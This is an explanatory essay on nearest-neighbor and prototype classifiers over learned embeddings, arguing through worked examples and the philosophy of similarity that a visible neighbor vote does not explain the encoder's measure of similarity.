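# Nearest-neighbor classifiers on learned embeddings: a visible vote over an unexplained measure of similarity

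## How does a nearest-neighbor classifier on learned embeddings reach a decision?

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new input by finding the most similar inputs in a collection that people have already labeled, then copying the label that most of those inputs have. The idea is about a thousand years old. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces it to the *Book of Optics*, in which Alhazen used it to explain how people recognize objects by sight. Fix and Hodges began its statistical theory with two reports in 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, given enough data, the method makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier.

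A nearest-neighbor classifier's decision depends on how it measures similarity. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works poorly, since two pictures of the same bird in different poses may have few pixel values in common. Current systems instead use a neural network, called the encoder, to turn each input into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand long. That list is the input's embedding, and the space of all possible embeddings is the latent space. The encoder and a fixed formula for comparing two embeddings together make up the learned similarity metric. A classifier that uses such a metric to fetch stored cases and combine their labels is called a retrieval classifier.

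### The steps and the formula

To set up the classifier, someone runs every labeled case through the encoder and stores each embedding with its label. The classifier then handles each new input (the query) in four steps.

1. The encoder computes the query's embedding.
2. A comparison formula scores that embedding against the stored ones.
3. The classifier keeps the *k* cases with the highest scores. These are the neighbors, and *k* is a whole number that the designer sets in advance.
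4. Each neighbor votes for its own label, and the label with the largest total becomes the prediction. This step is neighbor voting.

Write $f$ for the encoder, $s$ for the comparison formula, $x$ for the query, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the stored cases and their labels. The prediction is then

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} w_i \,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c],$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of *k* cases with the largest values of $s(f(x), f(x_i))$. The term $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ equals 1 if neighbor $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum adds up the votes for $c$. In a plain vote every weight $w_i$ is 1. In a weighted vote, closer neighbors count for more. The neural network enters only through $f$. The rest is arithmetic that a reader could do by hand.

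The usual choice for $s$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Many systems first scale all embeddings to length 1, which makes cosine similarity and straight-line distance rank the neighbors in the same order.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces two numbers for each photograph of a bird, and the store holds five photographs. The query's embedding is (2.0, 3.0), and a shorter straight-line distance means greater similarity. Case A, one of the stored photographs, differs from the query by 0.3 on the first number and 0.4 on the second, so its distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

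| Stored case | Label | Embedding | Distance from query | Weight (1 ÷ distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | finch | (2.3, 3.4) | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| B | sparrow | (2.9, 4.2) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| C | sparrow | (0.8, 4.6) | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| D | finch | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.5 | no vote |
| E | sparrow | (4.4, −0.2) | 4.0 | no vote |

With *k* = 3, the neighbors are A, B and C, and sparrow wins the plain vote two to one. If each neighbor's vote is instead weighted by one divided by its distance, finch gets 2.00 and sparrow gets 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17, so the label changes to finch even though the embeddings are the same.

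On large collections, the counting rule tends to matter less. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) compared four rules on ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.28 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Copying the single nearest neighbor's label gave 81.1% accuracy, a plain vote 83.2%, and the best weighted votes 83.6%. They found that accuracy fell under the older rules as *k* grew, because distant neighbors kept too much weight. Their own rule, which weights each neighbor by rank rather than exact distance, avoided the decline.

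Changing the encoder can change accuracy much more. In *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026), the same ten-neighbor vote over 218 classes of cuneiform sign was right 7.79% of the time with an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs and 16.29% of the time with one trained on cuneiform.

### Where the embedding comes from

Engineers train encoders in three main ways. One is ordinary classification. A standard image classifier has an encoder followed by a final layer that turns the embedding into a score for each class. Training adjusts the parameters of both parts, a little at a time, until the scores match the labels. Engineers can then discard the final layer and keep the encoder.

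Contrastive learning uses pairs of inputs to train an encoder to place matching inputs close together and non-matching inputs far apart. The definition of a match varies. In CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI, a match is a picture and its caption. *Retrieval-Based Cross-Domain Generalization in Optical Networks via Global Features* (2026) applies neighbor voting to connections in fiber-optic networks, and its training arranges the latent space by each connection's signal-quality class.

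Self-supervised learning needs no human labels, so the training set can be very large. Meta's DINO family of image encoders learns by self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to reproduce the output of another copy given a different crop of the same picture. According to *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026), the large model from which the smaller DINOv3 encoders derive was trained on roughly 1.7 billion web images.

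In all of these methods, people choose the data, the training objective, the network's architecture and the length of the embedding, but nobody decides that the 17th number should stand for beak length. Often the training objective doesn't determine what each number stands for either, because it depends only on the similarities between embeddings. Applying the same rotation to every embedding would change the individual numbers but preserve all distances and cosine similarities. The value of such an objective would therefore stay the same, and so would every vote.

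Encoders can also learn unwanted criteria of similarity. *DINO-KNN* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, 2026) labels small patches within an image by neighbor voting on DINOv3 embeddings. Earlier work had found that the DINOv3 embeddings of two patches can match because the patches sit at similar places in their images, even when their content differs. To remove this effect, the method encodes an image of pure noise, finds the 500 directions (out of 1,024) that dominate its embeddings, and deletes those directions from every other embedding. With five reference images, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rises from 48.1% to 50.2%.

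### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, weighted averaging and prototypes

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for neighbors at every layer of a trained classifier. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, and the method retrieves the 75 training cases whose lists at that layer are closest. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbors across all layers that have a different label. The candidate's score is the share of a few hundred labeled cases, held back for calibration, whose own counts are at least as high. The method predicts the label with the highest score. That score, called credibility, indicates how well the training data support the prediction. On traffic signs, the method reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for the unmodified network. When Papernot and McDaniel gave pictures of letters to a network trained on digits, credibility averaged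 6%, while the network's ordinary confidence averaged 33%. They also proposed the method as a defense against inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors.

The Deep Weighted Averaging Classifier has no cutoff at *k*. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, remove the network's final layer and let all the training cases vote, with weights that shrink rapidly with distance:

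$$P(y = c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\lVert f(x) - f(x_i)\rVert^2\right).$$

For the five birds above, this formula gives finch a probability of about 86%, nearly all of it from case A. Card and colleagues use the same vote to train the encoder. In each small batch of training cases, they predict each case's label from the others and adjust the encoder's parameters to improve those predictions, while the distance formula stays fixed. On eight of nine datasets, accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a conventional network of the same size. On the ninth, it was 76.0%, compared with 77.4% for the conventional network. Card and colleagues acknowledge that it remains hard to explain why a given case receives its weight.

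Prototype networks compare a query with a limited set of prototypes rather than searching the whole training set. The prototypes are reference cases, or parts of cases, learned during training. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first deep version, in which each prototype stood for a whole image. Fifteen prototypes were enough to classify handwritten digits with 99.22% accuracy. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) used prototypes for parts of images instead. Its network, ProtoPNet, keeps ten prototypes for each bird species, and training ties each one to a patch of a training photograph. For a new photograph, the network finds the patch closest to each prototype, converts the distance into a similarity score, and adds up the scores using learned weights. In one example, a picture of a clay-colored sparrow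 scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

Case-based classifiers include both retrieval classifiers and prototype networks, which differ in what a reader can inspect and change. A retrieval classifier displays whole cases, and its owner can add or delete one without retraining anything. A prototype network can show which part of the picture matched, but its prototypes and their weights are learned in training. Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, take a middle course by grouping the training cases of each class into clusters and comparing the query with the cluster centers. Too much compression hurts performance. When Alasmawi and colleagues replaced their stored patches with one average per class, the overlap score fell from 50.2% to 21.4%.

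### Neighbor search on frozen foundation models

Most recent systems use a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on broad data, as the encoder and leave its parameters unchanged, or "frozen". Only the store of labeled cases is specific to the task, which makes the classifier flexible. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, added 64 new categories to an ImageNet store just by inserting examples, and reached about 87% accuracy on them with almost no effect on the old ones. Neighbor voting has also become a routine test of new encoders. *Growing to See* (2026) follows a typical procedure, using the full ImageNet training set as the store and between 10 and 200 weighted neighbors per query.

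In applied systems the vote is often only part of the decision, and some systems don't take one. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine over 137 archived cases with 12 different diagnoses. A pathologist marks a region of a slide, gets back a ranked list of similar cases with their diagnoses, and decides how to weigh them. With the best of four encoders, the top case had the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time, averaged over the diagnoses, and at least one of the top five did 81.3% of the time. The plant-identification system in *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) searches 1.4 million images for 20 neighbors and combines their weighted vote with the output of a conventional classifier.

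Other systems pass the neighbors to a language model that can read images, as in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026). Geirhos and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Given the query and 50 labeled neighbors, Gemini reached 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.5% for the vote and 69.6% for Gemini without neighbors. But a second neural network then makes the final decision, so people can no longer check it by counting votes.

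### Terms for judging an explanation

An explanation is **faithful** if it describes what the model computed. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation that the model predicts someone's arrest "because they are black" might closely match its predictions, but it would be unfaithful because the model never used race. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people.

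An **inherently interpretable** model is one whose own computation is claimed to serve as its explanation. The standard example is a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that a reader can follow from the first question to the label. Chen and colleagues make the same claim for ProtoPNet, arguing that the network uses the displayed comparisons to classify.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, such as a second network that learns from human-written explanations to produce a sentence justifying each prediction. Neighbors can also serve as post hoc explanations. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes systems that attach a neighbor search to a conventional classifier and present similar training cases as the explanation. The output may look just like that of a retrieval classifier, but the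 prediction did not come from a vote among those neighbors.

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for predicting it. A model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. Blood-cell images, for example, vary with each laboratory's stain and microscope. If one laboratory supplied most of the leukemia images in a training set, the color of its stain would predict the diagnosis in that set but not elsewhere. Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues (2026) check for such dependence in *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* by testing their classifiers on an entire dataset that they kept out of training.

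## Why does a visible vote leave the prediction unexplained?

Papers on nearest-neighbor classifiers often present the neighbors as the explanation for a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel call their method more interpretable by design because the neighbors are ordinary inputs that people can look at and understand. *GraphNNK* (2026) replaces the last layer of a graph classifier (a network whose inputs are sets of linked points, such as molecules) with a weighted average over training cases, and lists better interpretability as a benefit. The usual reason for calling such models "self-interpretable", according to *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), is that they identify the training cases that determine the label.

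The main objection concerns the step before the vote. A reader can see which cases the classifier retrieved, but not why it retrieved them.

### The argument and its premises

1. The prediction depends on which stored cases the classifier retrieves.
2. For a given query and store, the learned similarity metric determines which cases those are.
3. The metric's encoder is a deep neural network, and nobody has an explanation of what it treats as similar.
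4. So the display of neighbors explains how the votes add up, but not why those cases got to vote.

The prediction depends on the retrieved cases because the voting formula sums over only the *k* neighbors. The exact choice of neighbors can matter little. If hundreds of finches surround a query, many different sets of neighbors would all give "finch". The choice matters more in a weighted vote, because the distances that select the cases also set their weights. The Deep Weighted Averaging Classifier skips retrieval and lets every training case vote, so the few cases shown may not determine the prediction.

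Neighbors can come only from the stored cases, so deleting a case can change a query's neighbors even when the encoder stays the same. The search method can also affect which neighbors are found. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, a fast method that compares the query only with a list of likely candidates, so it can miss a true neighbor. Neither the stored cases nor the search method explains what made the retrieved cases close to the query.

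The claim about the encoder is the easiest to challenge, because it isn't true of every nearest-neighbor classifier. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) include k-nearest neighbors among the interpretable methods they compare on tabular data. They argue that the similarity metric makes each feature's influence directly observable. Suppose two patients differ by 0.1 in age and 0.7 in blood pressure, both on a common scale. Their squared distance is 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50, 98% of which comes from blood pressure. The same arithmetic works on two embeddings, but the largest term might come from the 17th number, which isn't a named feature like blood pressure.

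Named features help only when there are few of them. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* points out that with high-dimensional inputs, the neighbors themselves may be too complex for people to interpret directly. It studies more precise explanations, such as a set of input features whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. A list of neighbors doesn't provide this guarantee. *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems* (2021) discusses a related problem in case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution of a similar old one. The similarity score in these systems is usually only a "shallow explanation", although people often describe the systems as an open box. The encoder makes similarity even harder to explain than it was in these older systems.

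Anyone who has the encoder's parameters can recompute every embedding, but the encoder remains unexplained without an account, short enough to follow, of which properties of the inputs make two embeddings close. If someone produced such an account for a particular encoder, the argument would no longer apply to a classifier that uses it.

The visible vote explains only part of the prediction. It accurately shows how the neighbors voted, and it allows checks that an ordinary classifier doesn't, such as finding a mislabeled neighbor and recounting without it. But it doesn't explain the encoder's part of the computation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) compares neighbors used only as a post hoc explanation to the case studies that a doctor cites to support a treatment plan. In a retrieval classifier, the vote does produce the label, and researchers dispute whether such a classifier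 should be called "inherently interpretable". The encoder can be the same network whether the neighbors determine the label or are only used to explain it afterward.

### Two metrics behind one display

A small example shows how much the display can leave unexplained. Suppose clinicians tend to lay a ruler beside skin lesions that worry them. A store holds four photographs, each with a lesion score (how suspicious the lesion looks, from 0 to 1) and a ruler number (1 if a ruler is in the picture, 0 if not). One encoder outputs only the lesion score, and another outputs only the ruler number. The distance between two photographs is the difference between their outputs, and the classifier uses the two nearest neighbors (*k* = 2).

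| Stored case | Label | (Lesion score, ruler) | Distance from (0.9, 1): lesion metric | Distance from (0.9, 1): ruler metric | Distance from (0.1, 1): lesion metric | Distance from (0.1, 1): ruler metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | (0.8, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | malignant | (1.0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | benign | (0.2, 0) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| D | benign | (0.1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 |

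For the query (0.9, 1), a suspicious lesion with a ruler, both metrics retrieve A and B and both votes are two to none for malignant, so a reader who saw only the neighbors and the vote could not tell which metric was used. For the query (0.1, 1), a harmless-looking lesion with a ruler, the lesion metric retrieves C and D and the prediction is benign, but the ruler metric retrieves A and B again and the prediction is malignant.

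Real encoders are more likely to mix the two features than to ignore one of them. Write $\ell$ for the lesion score, $r$ for the ruler number, and $w$ for the weight that the metric gives to the ruler:

$$d_w(x, x_i) = |\ell - \ell_i| + w\,|r - r_i|.$$

For the query (0.9, 1), cases A and B are at distance 0.1 whatever the value of $w$, because all three photographs contain a ruler. C and D are at least 0.7 away. Infinitely many metrics therefore produce the same display, and printing the distances next to the pictures wouldn't show which metric was used. For the query (0.1, 1), the label depends on $w$. When $w$ is below 0.6, the neighbors are C and D, and the label is benign. Between 0.6 and 0.9, they are A and D, and the vote is tied. Above 0.9, they are A and B, and the label is malignant.

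Papernot and McDaniel found the same ambiguity with a real photograph. Stock and Cissé had found that a widely used image classifier labeled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and they treated this as bias related to skin color. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images from the predicted class. Seven showed black players and three showed white players. The images also tended to resemble the query in the color of the ball in the air, the white clothing and the position of the arms, so the neighbors were consistent with several explanations. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbors were all white tennis players against green backgrounds. They concluded that the ball, in addition to skin color, had contributed to the first prediction.

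The evidence about the ball came from the crop, and the neighbors only suggested what to crop. The experiment didn't vary skin color. The search covered only the predicted class, so the display couldn't show whether images of another class were closer.

### When the encoder has already classified the input

In the limiting case, the encoder does all the classifying. Let $g$ be any black-box classifier, and let the encoder output the class that $g$ predicts, as a list with a 1 in that class's position and 0 everywhere else. Two inputs are then at distance 0 if $g$ puts them in the same class and $\sqrt{2}$ otherwise. If $g$ classifies a query as malignant, the query's neighbors are *k* stored cases that $g$ also classifies as malignant, chosen by the tie-breaking rule (assuming the store holds at least *k* such cases). If most of those cases really are malignant, the vote returns "malignant"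 too. If $g$ classifies every stored case correctly, the vote is always unanimous and the retrieval classifier gives the same answer as $g$ on every query.

When such a display puts a row of malignant lesions under a malignant prediction, it shows only two things beyond the output of $g$. It shows that $g$ put these cases in the same class, and it shows any stored labels that differ from that class. To a reader, though, the row looks like strong support for the prediction.

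Encoders from ordinary trained classifiers can come close to this limit because training arranges their embeddings so that one simple layer can identify the class. Papernot and McDaniel describe the output of a network's final layer as "the class itself". Their vote, which pools neighbors from every layer, correctly classified 99.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the unmodified network, and 90.9% of house numbers, compared with 90.6%. One would expect such similar accuracy if the vote mostly repeated the network's decision, though it doesn't prove that the two made the same predictions. Self-supervised encoders should be further from the limit because they are trained without class labels.

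The form of a vote is also easy to add to a network that never consults a stored case. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, fit a linear model to a trained network's embeddings by least squares. They then show that its score for any choice $c$ equals a sum over the training cases:

$$\hat{Q}(x, c) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, r_i(c), \qquad \alpha_i(x) = f(x_i)^\top G^{-1} f(x).$$

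Here $r_i(c)$ is the payoff of choice $c$ in case $i$. In a classification task, it could be 1 if $c$ is the correct label and 0 otherwise, so the sum looks much like a weighted vote. $G$ is a matrix computed from all the training embeddings, so the encoder determines every weight $\alpha_i(x)$.

Yan and colleagues caution that some weights can be negative, in which case they can't represent degrees of relevance. They also caution that the linear model is a stand-in for the network, and the two are guaranteed to make the same choice only when the winning score leads by more than twice the largest gap between the two models' scores. Within those limits, the method traces a decision to the cases that support and oppose it. But an explanation would also have to account for the weights. If writing a prediction as a weighted sum of cases were enough to explain it, fitting one linear layer would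 explain almost any network.

### Similar in what respect?

In his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we say very little when we call two things similar unless we name the respect in which they are similar. He wrote that the phrase "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled". The point was applied to neural networks only decades later.

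Counting shared properties can't rank the stored lesions by their similarity to the query. Suppose a property is the set of things that have it. In a world of $n$ things, any two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, because each of the other $n - 2$ things can be either in or out of a set that contains both. With four stored lesions and one query, every pair shares eight properties, so the query has as much in common with C as with A. A ranking requires someone to decide which properties count and how much, and that decision depends on the purpose. Goodman observed that at an airport, the pilot cares about the luggage's weight, while its owner cares about its destination.

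He applied the same reasoning to prediction. The future will certainly resemble the past in some way, but knowing this doesn't help us predict it, because any next point on a graph lies on some curve through the earlier points. Likewise, the query (0.1, 1) resembles the malignant cases in having a ruler and the benign cases in its lesion score, so an appeal to similar cases can support either label. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) describes the usual form of such an appeal, roughly "this image is a cat because similar images were also cats", and compares formulas for choosing the similar images, though the explanation is worded the same way whichever formula is used.

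A retrieval classifier escapes part of Goodman's criticism because its metric is a definite formula, which gives "similar" an exact meaning inside the system. But the user sees only the pictures and has to guess in what respect they are similar. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that a user who can't understand why two cases count as similar will hardly accept one as an explanation of the other. Poché and colleagues give an example that seems more worrying, in which two objects are both red and round, and a person credits the color while the model relied on the shape. That person would accept the explanation for the wrong reason.

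In *Respects for Similarity*, the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agree with Goodman that similarity must be judged in particular respects, but deny that naming those respects fully explains it. Most similarity judgments combine several properties, and the rule for combining them also matters. In the lesion example, the label changed with $w$ even though the two features stayed the same. Someone who learned only that the encoder responds to lesions and rulers would not know the prediction for (0.1, 1).

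Medin and colleagues also argue that comparing things helps determine the respects in which they are judged similar. They cite an experiment by Amos Tversky in which people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Medin and colleagues argue that Poland, then communist, made people think of political systems, while Norway made them think of geography.

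In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some of the drawings were ambiguous, such as a shape that could have either three or four prongs. Students tended to see in an ambiguous drawing whatever its companion clearly showed. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing agreed with the companion and 4.86 fitted the other interpretation. But with unambiguous drawings, students mostly mentioned the features that set the two apart.

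A typical encoder computes each embedding separately, so a picture's embedding doesn't depend on what it is compared with. But if the result for ambiguous drawings carries over to medical images, the comparison pictures can change what a reader sees. A faint shadow at the edge of a lesion might look like an irregular border when the photograph is beside two malignant lesions with irregular borders, whether or not the encoder responded to the shadow.

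### Using neighbors to diagnose the metric

The strongest reply to the argument is that the neighbors are evidence about the metric. Chen and Shah recommend using them to check whether a feature space and distance suit the task. The practitioner finds the validation cases (labeled cases kept out of training) that the classifier gets wrong, then looks at each one's neighbors to see why they tend to have the wrong label. This often gives clues to better features or a better distance.

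The procedure works in the lesion example if the validation set includes a benign lesion with a ruler. Suppose its numbers are (0.1, 1). If the ruler's weight is above 0.9, the classifier calls the lesion malignant, and the practitioner sees two neighbors that look nothing like it apart from the ruler. If the neighbors are instead C and D, the prediction is correct and the weight must be below 0.6. If (0.3, 1) also retrieves C and D, the weight must be below 0.3. A few well-chosen queries can therefore narrow the range of possible weights, which the display for (0.9, 1) did not narrow at all.

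Neighbors are also useful when the question can be answered without knowing the metric. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) shows two test images whose official labels are clearly wrong, next to correctly labeled neighbors that expose the mistake. Papernot and McDaniel found mislabeled digits by looking for images where their method strongly favored a label other than the official one. In both cases the neighbors only have to draw attention to the image, because a person can check the label by looking at it.

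This diagnosis fails when the data are confounded. In the store, every malignant case has a ruler and no benign case does. Suppose the validation set follows the same pattern, with clearly high lesion scores for the malignant cases and low ones for the benign. Every value of $w$ then retrieves A and B for the malignant queries and C and D for the benign ones. The classifier makes no errors to investigate, and examining more correct predictions would not reveal the ruler's influence. The problem would appear only later, for instance at a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler.

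The practitioner needs images that separate the ruler from malignancy, such as benign lesions with a ruler or malignant ones without, rather than more data of the same kind. Images from another hospital may include such cases and can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, unless that hospital also tends to photograph malignant lesions with a ruler. The practitioner can also crop the ruler out of a photograph and run the classifier again, as Papernot and McDaniel did with the football. But someone has to suspect the ruler first, and an edit can change more than the feature it targets. Both methods are harder to use for a feature people don't notice, such as a slight difference in color between two laboratories' stains.

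The diagnosis also requires labeled validation cases and time to compare many queries. A developer may have both, but a doctor with one patient usually has only one list of neighbors. For a suspicious lesion photographed with a ruler, that list is the same under either metric.

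## Do the few cases shown to the reader settle the prediction?

Even though the similarity measure is unexplained, the cases the classifier retrieves do produce the label. However, a reader often sees only some of them. The cases shown settle the prediction only if the hidden ones could not change the label, whatever they turned out to be. Some classifiers show every case that votes, others show the top few of many weighted cases, and prototype networks usually show the prototypes that match best.

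### Showing all *k* neighbors

A plain vote passes this test easily, because a reader who sees all *k* labels can repeat the whole count.

Fewer than *k* cases can be enough to settle the prediction. For two classes and an odd *k*, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* describes a ball growing around the query, where the prediction is the first label to have (*k* + 1)/2 cases inside the ball. With *k* = 5, three malignant cases therefore settle the prediction if no more than two benign cases are closer to the query than the farthest of the three.

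If the vote is weighted, the reader also needs the weights. In the bird example, case A (a finch) had weight 2.00 and case B (a sparrow) had 0.67, with *k* = 3. A reader who sees only A and B can tell that finch wins. The third neighbor is farther than B, so it weighs at most 0.67, and sparrow can reach at most 1.34. Case A alone would not settle the vote, because the two hidden neighbors could both be sparrows that weigh almost as much as A.

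None of this applies when the neighbors are a post hoc explanation for a network that did not use them to make its prediction. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) compared the predictions of such networks with the labels of the nearest training images, using 1,000 test images per dataset. The two matched for 99.8% of handwritten digits, but for only 88.1% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

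For each of 500 test images, they also removed its neighbors and retrained the network from scratch. This changed at most 1% of predictions on digits and 19% to 23% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, removing 20 neighbors changed no more predictions than removing one, so many of the changes may come from the randomness of retraining.

### Showing the top few of many weighted cases

When every training case votes, a short display leaves out most of the voters. Suppose the weights add up to 1. The displayed cases give a total of $a$ to the leading label and $b$ to its strongest rival, and the hidden cases hold the remaining weight $r$. In the worst case all of $r$ goes to the rival, so the display settles the label only if

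$$a - b > r.$$

If a reader is shown four sandals with weights of 0.03 each, the cases not shown hold the other 0.88 of the weight, so the prediction could still be something other than "sandal". Printing $r$ beside the pictures would let a reader check the condition.

The Deep Weighted Averaging Classifier labels a case by a weighted vote of the whole training set. Card and colleagues report that, for most test cases, a substantial share of the training set had to be counted before the remaining cases could no longer change the label. Yet a vote among the closest few usually gave the same label as the full vote. With ten cases, the two agreed on 98% of clothing images and 98% of film reviews, but on only 85% of programming questions and 77% of cases in Covertype, a tabular dataset about forests. A short display is therefore often a good guide to the label, but a reader can't tell from the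 displayed cases alone which predictions are the exceptions.

Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, use nearly the same vote and show the images with the largest weights. They also derive the exact effect of deleting one case. If a label has probability 0.60 and one case with that label has weight 0.05, deleting that case lowers the probability to (0.60 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.58. This calculation keeps the encoder fixed, although the deleted case may have been used to train it.

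Ranking cases by their effect on the prediction can show the reader different cases than ranking them by weight. For a photograph of a barbeton daisy, the images with the largest weights were mostly sunflowers, and they did the most to push the model away from the right answer. The most helpful images were daisies of other colors. But ranking by effect requires the correct label, so it can help a developer find errors but not a user with a new case.

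Designers can also train the model to concentrate its weights on fewer cases. *ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) compared softmax, a standard formula that gives every case some weight, with sparsemax, which sets small weights to exactly zero. It also tested sparsemax with a training penalty for spreading the weight. The table gives the median number of cases that made up 50% and 95% of the total weight, out of 32,768 stored cases for CIFAR-10 and 15,360 for census records.

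| Dataset | Weighting | Accuracy | Cases for 50% | Cases for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 91.69% | 317 | 1,898 |
| CIFAR-10 | sparsemax | 91.44% | 5 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | sparsemax and penalty | 91.26% | 2 | 4 |
| Census income | softmax | 85.64% | 2,263 | 12,419 |
| Census income | sparsemax | 85.58% | 20 | 67 |
| Census income | sparsemax and penalty | 85.41% | 3 | 7 |

So a handful of cases can carry almost all the weight while accuracy drops by less than half a percentage point. But ProtoAttend averages the cases' embeddings rather than their labels, and a further layer turns the average into a prediction, so a reader still can't check the prediction by counting labels. Arık and Pfister also observed that when the number of cases was reduced to one or two, those selected sometimes looked less relevant to people.

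The more recent *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) describes a model that shows the reader the top three prototypes but uses all the stored ones to make its prediction. A term in the training objective encourages the model to concentrate its weight on about three prototypes. But the term applies to the average over a batch of inputs, so the prediction for a particular input can still depend on many more.

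### Showing the most activated prototypes

Prototype networks raise the same problem. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) write in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that these models explain a prediction by showing the prototypes with the most evidence. *ProtoMask* (2025) treats the five most activated prototypes as the typical explanation for a user. But the prototypes that aren't shown also affect the prediction, because each class's score is a weighted sum of every prototype's activation (its highest similarity to any patch of the image).

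In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use an invented example to show how displaying only a few cases can mislead. A network with five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins and explains each prediction by displaying only the most activated prototype.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation in image 1 | Activation in image 2 |
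|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The display is the same for images 1 and 2, a royal beak with an activation of 8, but the predictions differ. For image 1, the emperor score is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 and the royal score is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the network predicts royal. For image 2, the emperor score rises to 137 while the royal score stays at 115, so the network predicts emperor.

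### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

Soria and colleagues propose a stricter kind of explanation. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an input's latent representation (the embeddings of its patches) that is sufficient for the prediction. Write $v$ for the input, $c$ for its predicted class, $f$ for the encoder and $\phi$ for the condition that those facts impose. The explanation is correct if

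$$\text{for every input } x: \quad \phi(f(x), f(v)) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network predicts } c \text{ for } x.$$

The simplest version displays prototypes from highest activation to lowest until the prediction is certain. Each hidden activation must therefore lie between zero and the smallest displayed one. The method assigns the hidden prototypes whichever values in that range most favor a rival class, and stops when no rival can win.

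For image 1, showing only the royal beak does not settle the prediction, because every hidden activation could be as high as 8. Also showing the emperor neck patch, which has an activation of 3, caps the rest at 3. The emperor score can then be at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81, while the royal score is at least 15 + 80 = 95, so these two prototypes guarantee "royal penguin". The neck patch is evidence for the other species, but showing it helps because it limits what the hidden prototypes could contribute. For image 2, four of the five prototypes must be shown to guarantee the prediction.

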